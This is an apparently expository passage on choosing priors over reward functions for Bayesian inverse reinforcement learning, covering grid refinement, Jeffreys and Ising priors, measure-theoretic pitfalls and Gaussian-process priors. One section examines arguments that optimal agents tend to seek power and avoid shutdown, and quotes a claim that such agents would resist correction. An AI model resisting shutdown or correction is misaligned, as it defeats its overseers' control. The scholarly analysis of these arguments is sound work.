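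This certainty can outweigh a lot of evidence. Suppose one plan spends equal time in every cell of the left half of the track, another does the same on the right, and each plan's value is its average reward. Suppose also that $\alpha=10$ and the person picks the left plan in 90 out of 100 answers. The table gives the observer's probability that she will pick it again, computed at the most probable value of the difference between the two averages.

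| Number of cells | Prior standard deviation of the difference | Probability of "left" next time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.0115 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00115 | 0.50 |

The person has given the same answers in every row. With a million cells, the observer attributes ninety answers out of a hundred to chance.

### Rescaling the rewards as the grid gets finer

TU Berlin's *Gaussian Measures on Function Spaces*, a course text on imaging, describes the same problem with pixels. If each of $n$ pixels has an independent normal value with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected sum of squares is $n\sigma^2$, which grows without bound as $n$ increases. Refining an image from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128, with the same variance per pixel, quadruples this sum. As with the bounds on the sine coefficients, the variances of a normal prior along perpendicular directions must shrink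 fast enough that their sum is finite.

On the track, we could weight each squared reward by the width of its cell, which keeps the expected total at $\sigma^2$, but there is still no limiting function. The average reward over any fixed stretch of track tends to zero, so a limiting function would average zero over every stretch. It would then be zero almost everywhere, which contradicts a total of $\sigma^2$.

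We could instead multiply each cell's variance by $N$. The average over the left half then has variance $2\sigma^2$ however fine the grid is, but with $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 cells, a single cell's reward has a standard deviation of 100. The limit is white noise, which assigns a random number to each stretch of track, independently for stretches that do not overlap. White noise isn't a distribution over reward functions because it has no value at a point, so the reward for an agent at position 0.3 would be undefined.

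Ramachandran and Amir shrink the rewards in their main theorem about computation. With a uniform prior and $R_{\max}=O(1/N)$, meaning a bound that falls at least as fast as a constant divided by $N$, they prove that their Monte Carlo sampler, PolicyWalk, samples the posterior to within an error $\varepsilon$ in $O(N^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps. The proof needs the unnormalised log-likelihood to be concave up to an error

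$$\beta=\frac{2\alpha N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

because the bound on the number of steps contains a factor $e^{2\beta}$. Shrinking $R_{\max}$ in proportion to $1/N$ holds $\beta$ constant.

With a fixed $\alpha$, however, this assumption makes the expert's choices much less informative. Take $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, two actions and $R_{\max}=1/N$. Two Q-values can then differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)=20/N$. With 1,000 states, that is 0.02, so the expert chooses the better action with probability at most 0.505. After 50 observed choices, the likelihoods of any two reward functions differ by a factor of at most 2.7. With 100,000 states and the same number of choices, the factor is at most 1.01, so the posterior is nearly identical to the prior.

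Ramachandran and Amir remark that the assumption is not really a restriction, because multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. This is true of planning, but the rescaling comes after the inference, which used rewards so small that the expert looked almost random. Raising $\alpha$ in proportion to $N$ restores the likelihood, but $\beta$ then also grows in proportion to $N$, so the bound grows exponentially. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PolicyWalk is fast in such cases, though it may be.

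### A flat prior on a sphere

Another even-handed prior fixes the overall size of the reward function and treats every direction alike. It is uniform on the sphere of reward vectors whose $N$ squared rewards add up to $N$, so the root-mean-square reward is 1. With three states, each reward on its own is uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. As $N$ grows, the joint distribution of any fixed number of the rewards approaches that of independent standard normals, a result usually credited to Maxwell and Poincaré.

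We can generate a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius $\sqrt N$ by drawing $N$ independent standard normals, dividing the vector by its length, and multiplying by $\sqrt N$. The direction is uniform because the joint density of the normals depends only on length. By the law of large numbers, the original length is close to $\sqrt N$ when $N$ is large, so the division and multiplication nearly cancel and the first few coordinates barely change. A flat prior on the sphere therefore approaches Ramachandran and Amir's normal prior as $N$ grows, with the same near-certainty about averages.

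### Flat in which description?

If a reward $r$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, it exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.5. If $r^2$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ instead, the probability is 0.75, because $r$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $r^2$ exceeds 0.25. Both priors can be called flat, the first over $r$ and the second over $r^2$.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls to show how large the effect can be. An observer may assign equal probability to every number of black balls from 0 to 1,000, or to every one of the $2^{1000}$ sequences of colours. The second choice makes a roughly even split almost certain, because far more sequences have about 500 black balls than have very few or very many.

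With 1,000 states in place of the balls, each either good or bad, an observer who considers all assignments equally probable is over 99% sure that between 45% and 55% of the states are good. A second observer considers all counts of good states equally probable, as well as all assignments with the same count, and so gives that range a probability of about 10%. If ten randomly chosen states all turn out to be good, the first observer still gives the next state a probability of one half of being good, while the second gives it $11/12$. Being indifferent about assignments thus makes the states independent, so an observer needs a different kind of indifference, such as indifference about counts, to generalise.

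Rathmanner and Hutter point out that indifference is safe when one renames finitely many hypotheses, but can fail when one groups them differently. Refining a grid is such a regrouping. If a cell's reward is uniform on $[-1,1]$, it lies more than 0.5 from zero with probability 0.5. If we split the cell in two, give each half an independent reward uniform on the same interval, and take the old cell's reward to be their average, that probability falls to 0.25. A flat prior on $2N$ cells therefore assigns different probabilities to the rewards of the same stretches of track than a flat prior on $N$ cells does.

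The choice of description can also determine what kind of function the observer expects. Instead of the $N$ rewards, we could list the first reward and then the change from each cell to the next. If the rewards are independent normals with equal variances, knowing one cell's reward doesn't help predict its neighbour's. If instead the reward starts from zero and the changes are independent normals with variance $1/N$, the rewards form a random walk. On a fine grid, the random walk's rewards at positions 0.50 and 0.51 have a correlation of 0.99, and the standard deviation of its average reward over the whole track stays at about 0.58 as the grid gets finer.

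The improper flat prior is the same in both lists because converting one list into the other preserves volume. But it has no infinite-dimensional counterpart, and the proper priors that might replace it differ completely between the two lists.

### Jeffreys priors

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior in every parametrisation. The prior's density is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the data change as the parameters $\theta$ vary. When we change parameters, this square root changes by the factor that a probability density requires.

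For a choice between two options whose rewards differ by $d$, the Boltzmann model gives the first option a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\alpha d})$, and the Fisher information about $d$ is $\alpha^2p(1-p)$. The Jeffreys prior on $d$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and in terms of $p$ it is

$$\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which has the shape of the Beta prior in the table above. Unlike the flat prior on $d$, it is a proper distribution. It gives a probability of 0.41 to the person preferring one of the options more than nine times in ten. It also depends on $\alpha$ and on what the observer plans to ask, so two observers with different questionnaires start with different priors about the same person.

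The rule uses $\sqrt{\det I}$ as a density with respect to Lebesgue measure, which does not exist in infinite dimensions. The determinant also fails, because a finite questionnaire carries information about only finitely many combinations of rewards and $I$ is zero in all other directions. $I$ can also be zero in some direction with finitely many states, since adding a constant to every reward never changes the answer to a comparison between two states. In that case, the observer can fix one reward at zero and apply the rule to the rest.

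Taking a limit of finite Jeffreys priors doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose the questionnaire compares each of $N$ states with a reference outcome whose reward is zero. Each answer then depends on only one reward, so the information matrix is diagonal and the Jeffreys prior is a product of $N$ priors, one for each reward. The rewards are independent again, so their average becomes certain as $N$ grows.

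### The Ising prior and the adventure games

Ramachandran and Amir tested one alternative to independence. They generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base. In each game, an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state is a list of yes-or-no features describing where the agent is and facts such as whether it has a key or a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature, and neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent picks up the treasure chest, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

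To express this, they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours:

$$P(R)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')}R(s)R(s')-H\sum_sR(s)\Big).$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours, $Z$ is a normalising constant, and $H$ shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, $J$ must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards, and the rewards must be bounded for $Z$ to be finite.

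Ramachandran and Amir compared the Ising prior with independent uniform and normal priors on games of different sizes, and measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones. They report that the Ising prior did "significantly better", as expected when neighbouring states have similar rewards. But they tried only one kind of game and do not report the values of $J$ and $H$, so the experiment doesn't show how much the result depends on tuning.

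An Ising prior with fixed coupling also changes with the grid. Take a chain of cells whose rewards are either 1 or −1, with $J=-1$ and $H=0$. Neighbours have a correlation of $\tanh1\approx0.76$, and cells ten steps apart have one of $0.76^{10}\approx0.07$. If we divide each cell into ten and keep the same $J$, points that were neighbours are now ten steps apart, so their correlation drops to 0.07. Strengthening the coupling to about $J=-2.15$ restores it to 0.76. The observer therefore has to decide how similar rewards are at a given distance along the track, and then choose $J$ to match the grid. With a Gaussian-process prior, the observer specifies that similarity directly.

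### Claims about "most" reward functions

A claim that "most" reward functions have some property also needs a measure. The best-known such claims concern power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies MDPs with finitely many states. It defines a state's power as the agent's optimal value from that state on, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. This value excludes the state's own reward and is rescaled to remove the effect of the discount factor. If rewards are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of $1/2$, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of $2/3$, the expected maximum of two draws.

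Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits rather than this one distribution. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that result from permuting which state gets which reward. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as its opposite is. Suppose one action gives the agent a set of options that includes a relabelled copy of what another action gives. Swapping the matching states then turns each reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. With further conditions on which states the agent can reach, they conclude that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They note that this counting gives the members of an orbit equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice.

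A prior that gives all states equal weight is exchangeable, meaning that it does not change when we relabel the states. Independent, identically distributed rewards are one example. An exchangeable prior can include correlations, but every pair of states must have the same correlation, so rewards at nearby states can't be more strongly correlated than rewards at distant ones.

Suppose an agent chooses between permanent shutdown and a room with $n$ states, can stay in any state forever, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Under an exchangeable prior without ties, each of the $n+1$ states, counting shutdown, is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is optimal with probability $1/(n+1)$. This probability is $1/4$ if an observer divides the room into 3 states and $1/3{,}001$ if the observer divides the same room into 3,000.

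Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this dependence into an objection. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender who accepts this conclusion must also accept that giving agents a Dreamland is an easy way to make them harmless. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but that means no longer counting states, and so abandoning the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

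I find the second reply more plausible as a prior. If the rewards of all Dreamland states are perfectly correlated, Dreamland counts as one state however finely we divide it. But such a prior isn't exchangeable, and the same reasoning applies to 3,000 nearly identical positions in a room.

Even counting orbit members can fail when there are infinitely many states. The reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all others has one orbit member for each state, and no probability distribution gives infinitely many members equal positive weight. If the room and Dreamland each contain infinitely many states, infinitely many members favour each, so counting can't show that one is favoured more often. Claims that don't depend on weights still hold when the states are refined. For example, adding options without removing any never lowers the agent's optimal value, whatever the reward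 function.

Defenders have relaxed several other assumptions. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a partial defence that works for any permutation-symmetric distribution over utility functions, uniform or not. Tarsney also concedes that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the tendency can't be used to make predictions there. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument beyond optimal agents to any decision procedure that a change of parameters can redirect from one outcome to another. "Most" then refers to parameter settings. Both defences still rely on permutation symmetry, so they still depend on how the observer divides up the outcomes.

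Moving from a count of reward functions to a probability is a separate issue. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) argues that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Turner and colleagues are more cautious. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no prior information, and that we do have some, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function in the orbit without bad incentives.

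Thorstad answers that we can learn little from permutations about agents that learn their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Most permutations of these numbers favour a crime, and adding crimes to the list would increase that proportion without making him more likely to have become a criminal. In Bayesian terms, training is evidence, and a posterior need not be symmetric even if the prior was. This does not show that trained agents will accept being shut down, but anyone who argues that they won't has to say which reward functions training makes probable, which can't be determined by counting permutations.

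## How a distribution over functions is built and which functions it excludes

A prior over functions of a continuous position does not change when an observer divides the track more finely. The usual way to build one is to choose a joint distribution for the rewards at every finite list of positions. This defines probabilities on the set of all real functions on the track, but it leaves some questions that matter for planning unanswered.

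### Kolmogorov's extension theorem

Let the track be $[0,1]$, and let every real-valued function on it be a candidate, including functions that jump at every position. For each finite list of positions, the observer chooses a joint distribution for the rewards there. These distributions must be consistent, meaning that reordering the positions only reorders the rewards, and dropping a position gives the distribution chosen for the shorter list. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, exactly one probability measure on the set of all functions then has the chosen distributions.

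The measure assigns probabilities to a σ-algebra of events, meaning a collection of sets closed under complements and countable unions. Here it is the smallest σ-algebra that contains every condition on finitely many rewards, such as "$R(0.2)>1$ and $R(0.7)<0$". Each event in it depends on the rewards at only countably many positions. This is true of the basic conditions, a complement depends on the same positions as the original event, and a countable union of events depends on countably many countable sets of positions, whose union is also countable.

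The set of continuous functions is therefore not an event. If it were, membership would depend only on a function's values at some countable set $C$ of positions. Suppose we change the zero function's value to 1 at one position outside $C$. The new function agrees with the zero function on $C$, so the event would contain both or neither, yet only the zero function is continuous. If we instead change the values to 1, 2, 3, ... at infinitely many positions outside $C$, the new function is unbounded and has no maximum, so the set of bounded functions and the set of functions with a maximum are not events either.

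The Boltzmann likelihood depends on $Q^*$, which contains a maximum over actions. If the expert can move to any position on the track, that maximum may involve uncountably many rewards. Suppose one process gives every position a reward of 0, while another picks a position uniformly at random, gives it a reward of 1 and gives every other position 0. At any finite list of positions, both processes give only zeros with probability 1, so Kolmogorov's theorem produces the same measure for both. But an expert who knows the reward function can get a reward of 1 under the second process and only 0 under the first.

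In *Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel*, Da Costa, Pförtner and colleagues (2023) accept this ambiguity because machine learning applications involve observing a function at only finitely many points. They count a process as continuous if some process with the same finite-dimensional distributions has continuous draws. The observer can then choose that version.

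### Aumann's theorem and expected utility

An observer who is unsure of a person's utility function and of an action's outcome has to average over both. Fubini's theorem allows the two averages to be taken in either order, but only under a measurability condition. An example based on a construction of Sierpiński's shows that the two orders can give different results when that condition fails.

If the continuum hypothesis holds, we can order the outcomes in $[0,1]$ so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let $y$ be drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and let the utility function $u_y$ give 1 to every outcome that precedes $y$ in this order and 0 to the rest. Suppose a lottery also draws an outcome uniformly from $[0,1]$. For any fixed $y$, only countably many outcomes have utility 1, so the lottery's expected utility is 0. For any fixed outcome, all but countably many values of $y$ give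 it utility 1, so its average utility over $y$ is 1. The lottery is therefore worth 0 if we average over outcomes first and 1 if we average over utility functions first.

Fubini's theorem requires the evaluation map $(u,x)\mapsto u(x)$ to be jointly measurable. This means that, for each number $c$, we can build the set of pairs $(u,x)$ with $u(x)>c$ from products of an event about utility functions and an event about outcomes, using complements and countable unions. *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* (Aumann, 1961) shows that no σ-algebra on the set of all Borel functions from $[0,1]$ to itself, even the one that contains every subset, makes evaluation jointly measurable.

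The proof is by contradiction and relies on how many steps it takes to build a Borel set. Suppose evaluation were jointly measurable, and consider only functions with values 0 and 1. The pairs $(u,x)$ with $u(x)=1$ would form a set that can be built from product sets in some countable number of steps. Fixing $u$ would then give a way to build the set of outcomes where $u$ equals 1 in at most that many steps. But that set can be any Borel set, and for every countable bound, some Borel sets take more steps to build.

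Smaller sets of functions can avoid the problem. Continuous functions have Baire class 0, pointwise limits of sequences of them have class at most 1, limits of those have class at most 2, and so on through the countable ordinals. Aumann proves that a set of functions from $[0,1]$ to itself has a suitable σ-algebra exactly when a single countable ordinal bounds the classes of all its members. This condition allows the set of all step functions, since each has class at most 1. The set of functions $u_y$ also meets the condition, but picking $y$ at random does not assign a probability to every event in the σ-algebra required for evaluation.

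Dudley, in *A Counterexample on Measurable Processes*, found a related failure with a Gaussian process, again assuming the continuum hypothesis. The process is jointly measurable in position and chance, but evaluation is not measurable when we treat the process's distribution as a measure on the space of all functions. So the difficulty can come from the space rather than the random function.

### Continuous functions and quasi-Borel spaces

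The simplest fix is to allow only continuous reward functions on a compact set such as the track, and to define the distance between two functions as their largest difference in value. This space is separable, and a continuous function's values at the rational positions determine all the others. The maximum reward exceeds 10 exactly when the reward at some rational position does, so "the maximum reward exceeds 10" is now an event. Evaluation is continuous in the function and the position together, so it is jointly measurable.

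A criterion of Kolmogorov and Chentsov tells the observer when the chosen distributions allow this. A continuous version exists if, for some positive constants $a$, $b$ and $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R(s)-R(t)|^a\le C\,|s-t|^{1+b}$$

for all positions $s$ and $t$. As the grid gets finer, the random walk of the previous section approaches the Wiener process, in which $R(s)-R(t)$ is normal with variance $|s-t|$. The fourth power of this difference has mean $3|s-t|^2$, so the criterion holds with $a=4$, $b=1$ and $C=3$. Independent standard normal rewards fail it, because the difference has variance 2 however close the positions are. Kolmogorov's theorem still gives them a prior on the set of all functions, but it has no continuous version, and the average reward over a stretch of track has no distribution under it.

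The other repair keeps all measurable functions and changes the foundations of probability. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) starts from random variables instead of events. A quasi-Borel space is a set $X$ with a collection of maps from the real line to $X$, which serve as its random elements. The collection must contain every constant map. It must also contain any map made by applying a measurable function from the line to itself and then a map in the collection, and any map made by splitting the line into countably many disjoint Borel pieces and using a map from the collection on each piece. A probability measure on $X$ is a random element together with an ordinary probability measure on the line.

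For utility functions, a map $r\mapsto u_r$ counts as a random element only if $u_r(x)$ is jointly measurable in $r$ and $x$. Expected utility is then a double integral over $r$ and $x$ that can be computed in either order. The Sierpiński prior's map $y\mapsto u_y$ fails this condition, so the prior is not a probability measure in this framework.

Heunen and colleagues apply the framework to a short program that draws a slope and an intercept from normal distributions with standard deviation 3, returns the corresponding straight line, and updates on five noisy observations. The program defines a prior and a posterior on functions from the real line to itself, although working with the slope and intercept alone would give the same answer. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that quasi-Borel probability agrees with the standard theory on the spaces that statisticians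 usually use. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises the idea by allowing sources of randomness other than the real line and dropping the condition about disjoint pieces. Continuous functions are enough for the priors in the rest of this section.

### A Gaussian prior from a kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) is a random function whose values at any finite list of positions are jointly normal. If the mean is zero everywhere, the observer only has to choose a kernel $k(s,t)$, the covariance between the rewards at $s$ and $t$. Dropping a position deletes one row and one column of the covariance matrix, so Kolmogorov's conditions hold.

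The kernel must be symmetric and must give every weighted sum of rewards a variance of at least zero. Some natural measures of similarity fail the second condition. For example, suppose every reward has variance 1, and two rewards have correlation 1 if their positions are at most 0.1 apart and correlation 0 otherwise. Then the variance of $R(0)-R(0.08)+R(0.16)$ would be $3-2-2=-1$.

A common choice that passes is the squared-exponential kernel,

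$$k(s,t)=\sigma^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(s-t)^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward and $\ell$ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.61 between positions one length scale apart, and 0.01 between positions three length scales apart. Given a kernel, an observer can compute a posterior from demonstrations, the subject of the next section.

### The same prior from a random series

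The observer can also write the reward function as a sum of fixed waves with random coefficients. Using the sine waves $f_n(s)=\sqrt2\sin(n\pi s)$ from the section on uniform priors, let

$$R(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\sqrt{\lambda_n}\,Z_n\,f_n(s),$$

where the $Z_n$ are independent standard normals and $\lambda_n$ is the variance of the $n$th coefficient. As in the pixel example, the variances must have a finite sum.

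If they don't, the squared size $S=\sum_n\lambda_nZ_n^2$ is infinite with probability 1. To see this, compute

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{-S/2}=\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda_n}},$$

which is zero when $\sum_n\lambda_n$ is infinite. Since $e^{-S/2}$ is never negative, it can have mean zero only if $S$ is infinite almost surely. Equal variances give the white noise of the previous section, and even $\lambda_n=1/n$ shrinks too slowly.

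With $\lambda_n=1/n^2$, the series converges, and its kernel is

$$k(s,t)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda_nf_n(s)f_n(t)=\pi^2\big(\min(s,t)-st\big).$$

This is the kernel of a rescaled Wiener process that must return to zero at the end of the track. The two constructions therefore give the same prior. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008) prove in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* that every mean-zero Gaussian random element of a separable Banach space can be written as a series of this kind, though the functions in it need not be sine waves.

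An observer who starts from a kernel therefore still gets shrinking variances. For the squared-exponential kernel, the variances of the waves on the track sum to $\sigma^2$ whatever the length scale. A shorter length scale spreads that total over more waves, but it can't give infinitely many waves the same positive variance.

### How the prior ranks functions

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel measures how strongly the prior resists each function. In the series form, it contains the functions $h=\sum_nc_nf_n$ for which

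$$\|h\|^2=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{c_n^2}{\lambda_n}$$

is finite. A coefficient counts for more when its prior variance is small. We can also build the RKHS from the kernel alone, by taking weighted sums of the functions $k(s_i,\cdot)$ and then adding limits.

The ratio of the probability of a small ball around $h$ to that of an equally small ball around zero approaches $e^{-\|h\|^2/2}$ as the balls shrink. With $\lambda_n=1/n^2$, the slowest wave $f_1$ and the wave $f_{100}$ both have a root-mean-square size of 1, but their squared norms are 1 and 10,000. A very small ball around $f_1$ is therefore about $10^{2171}$ times as probable as an equally small ball around $f_{100}$.

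Draws from the prior are rougher than the members of its RKHS. For a random draw, $c_n^2/\lambda_n=Z_n^2$, and these terms sum to infinity, so the RKHS has probability zero. In *Small Sample Spaces for Gaussian Processes*, Karvonen (2021) looks for a small set that describes the draws, using probability-one sets built from rescaled versions of the RKHS. The functions common to all those sets are those for which $c_n^2/\lambda_n$ stays between two positive bounds.

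### The support of a Gaussian prior

The support is the smallest closed set of functions with probability 1. For a mean-zero Gaussian prior on a separable Banach space, it is the closure of the RKHS, which consists of the RKHS and every function its members approximate arbitrarily closely. van der Vaart and van Zanten begin their proof by showing that every ball around zero has positive probability. Countably many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the space, so at least one has positive probability. Two independent draws $V$ and $W$ both fall in that ball with positive probability, and $V-W$ is then within $2\varepsilon$ of zero. Since $(V-W)/\sqrt2$ has the same distribution as $W$, $W$ is within $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ of zero with positive probability. Shifting the prior by a member of the RKHS doesn't change which events have probability zero, so every ball around such a member also has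 positive probability.

When the distance between two functions is their largest difference, the support of the sine-series prior contains only functions that are zero at both ends of the track, because every sine wave in the series is zero there. A reward function that assigns 1 to reaching the end is therefore outside the support. Adding an independent random straight line to each function drawn from the prior fixes this case. *Thomas Bayes' walk on manifolds* (2012) gives a Gaussian prior whose support is the whole Banach space it uses.

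Observations can't enlarge the prior's support. As Alexanderian explains in *Why can't we define PDFs in infinite dimensions?*, the posterior has a density with respect to the prior, so any set with prior probability zero also has posterior probability zero. The Boltzmann likelihood is always positive at a finite $\alpha$, so finitely many choices don't rule out any more functions. *Bayesian inverse problems with non-conjugate priors* (2012) notes that the posterior cannot converge to the truth when the truth lies outside the support. The section on badly chosen priors discusses this problem.

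### How smooth the draws are

Even when the support contains every continuous function, the draws can all belong to a much narrower class. The kernel's behaviour at short distances determines how smooth the draws are. If the covariance $k(h)$ depends only on the distance $h$ between two positions, the slope between their rewards, $(R(s+h)-R(s))/h$, has variance $2(k(0)-k(h))/h^2$. For $k(h)=e^{-|h|}$ this is about $2/|h|$, which grows without bound as $h$ shrinks, so the draws have no derivative. For the squared-exponential kernel, the variance approaches $\sigma^2/\ell^2$.

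Da Costa and colleagues work out the exact smoothness for the common kernels, including the Matérn family, which has a smoothness parameter $\nu$.

| Kernel | Draws |
|---|---|
| Wiener, $\min(s,t)$ | Continuous, without a derivative |
| Matérn, $\nu=1/2$ (the kernel $e^{-\lvert h\rvert}$) | Continuous, without a derivative |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ | One continuous derivative and no more |
| Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ | Two continuous derivatives and no more |
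| Squared exponential | Infinitely many derivatives |

A person's reward that falls in proportion to the distance from the middle of the track, $R(s)=-|s-0.5|$, has a kink. The last three priors in the table assign probability zero to the set of all functions with a kink. But this function is still in the support of each prior, because smooth functions can be arbitrarily close to it.

Squared-exponential draws are also analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. We can show this by expanding the kernel. With $\sigma=1$,

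$$k(s,t)=e^{-s^2/2\ell^2}\,e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n!}\Big(\frac{st}{\ell^2}\Big)^n,$$

and this is the kernel of the random series

$$R(s)=e^{-s^2/2\ell^2}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{Z_n}{\sqrt{n!}}\Big(\frac{s}{\ell}\Big)^n.$$

The normal variables $Z_n$ grow so much more slowly than $\sqrt{n!}$ that the power series converges for every $s$. The RKHS contains every polynomial multiplied by $e^{-s^2/2\ell^2}$. These products can approximate any continuous function on the track arbitrarily closely, so the support contains every continuous function on the track.

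An analytic function's values on one small interval determine it everywhere. An observer with this prior who learned the exact rewards between 0 and 0.01 would therefore know the reward at every other position. A person's values seem unlikely to work like this.

The series also shows that an observer can use little of this certainty. Knowing the reward and its first $m$ derivatives at position 0 fixes $Z_0,\dots,Z_m$. The fraction of prior variance remaining at position $s$ is then the probability that a Poisson variable with mean $s^2/\ell^2$ exceeds $m$. One length scale away, knowing the reward and its first three derivatives leaves 2% of the variance. Five length scales away, knowing the first ten leaves more than 99.9%, and it takes about forty to reduce this to 0.2%. Nobody can measure forty derivatives of a person's values, so in practice the prior supports confident extrapolation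 over a length scale or two and hardly any beyond that.

### Prohibitions and lexicographic preferences

Some values involve a sharp line, such as a reward of 0 for every position up to 0.6 and −30 for every position beyond it. A continuous function can't jump, so near the line it must differ from this reward by at least 15, or by amounts as close to 15 as we like. No continuous function stays within 14 of the step at every position, so any prior on continuous functions gives that neighbourhood probability zero, and the step is outside the prior's support whatever kernel is used.

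The conclusion depends on how we measure distance. In root-mean-square distance, a straight ramp from 0 to −30 over a width of 0.01, centred on the line, is only 0.87 away from the step, and steeper ramps are closer. An observer who cares about average reward along the track could accept the ramp. But the ramp is a poor approximation for an agent that operates just past the line, because it assigns about half the true penalty there. If the observer knows where the line is, they can solve the problem by adding a random multiple of the step to the prior.

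Lexicographic preferences are harder to represent. Suppose each outcome has a level of safety $a$ and a level of income $b$, both between 0 and 1, and a person always prefers more safety, using income only to break ties. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function represents this ordering. If $u$ did, $u(a,1)$ would be greater than $u(a,0)$ for each level of safety $a$, and we could pick a rational number between the two. For a higher level of safety, both utilities would exceed $u(a,1)$, so the rational number would be different. We would therefore need a different rational number for each of uncountably many levels of safety, but there are only countably many rational numbers.

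No prior over real-valued utility functions includes these preferences, and using quasi-Borel spaces or a different kernel doesn't change that. But if safety and income each take only whole-number levels from 0 to 100, the utility function $101a+b$ represents the preferences, where $a$ is the safety level and $b$ is the income level.

Real-valued utility functions cannot represent some preferences over gambles. Suppose a person prefers \$2 to \$1 and \$1 to death, and would never accept any chance of death to gain the extra dollar. Let the difference in utility between \$1 and \$2 be 1, and the difference between death and \$1 be $M$. The gamble has higher expected utility whenever the probability of death is below $1/(1+M)$, so no finite $M$ represents a refusal at every probability. A prior over real utilities, bounded or unbounded, can only approximate this refusal with large penalties.

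### When two Gaussian priors disagree about what is possible

As the section on uniform priors showed, only some shifts of a Gaussian prior preserve its null sets. By the Cameron-Martin theorem, these are the shifts by functions in the RKHS. After any other shift, the old and new priors each give probability 1 to a set that has probability 0 under the other.

In the series form, let $b_n$ be the shift of the $n$th coefficient in units of its standard deviation. The first $N$ coefficients give the statistic

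$$T_N=\frac{\sum_{n\le N}b_nZ_n}{\sum_{n\le N}b_n^2},$$

where $Z_n$ now stands for the coefficient in the same units. Its mean is 0 without the shift and 1 with it, and its variance is $1/\sum_{n\le N}b_n^2$. If the squares have an infinite sum, which means that the shift is outside the RKHS, the variance tends to zero and the full list of coefficients tells the priors apart with certainty. If the sum is finite, some doubt always remains.

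By the Feldman-Hajek theorem, any two Gaussian priors on the same space either give probability 0 to exactly the same sets or give probability 1 to disjoint sets. When both priors have mean zero and use the same independent waves, the first case holds exactly when the squared differences between 1 and the ratio of the two variances for each wave have a finite sum. Changing the variances of finitely many waves therefore leaves the sets of probability 0 unchanged, as long as the variances stay positive, but multiplying every variance by the same factor other than 1 produces a prior that gives probability 1 to a set disjoint from the original's.

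The law of large numbers proves this last case directly. Let two observers use the same variances $\lambda_n$ up to an overall factor, so that $R=\sigma\sum_n\sqrt{\lambda_n}Z_nf_n$, with $\sigma=10$ for one and $\sigma=11$ for the other. Let $c_n$ be the coefficient of $f_n$ in $R$. Then $c_n^2/\lambda_n=\sigma^2Z_n^2$, and the average of these numbers over the first $N$ waves satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{c_n^2}{\lambda_n}\longrightarrow\sigma^2$$

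with probability 1. The first observer is certain that the reward function belongs to the set where this limit is 100. The second is certain that it belongs to the set where the limit is 121. No function is in both. The same happens with standard deviations of 10 and 10.001, even though an observer would have no reason to choose one over the other.

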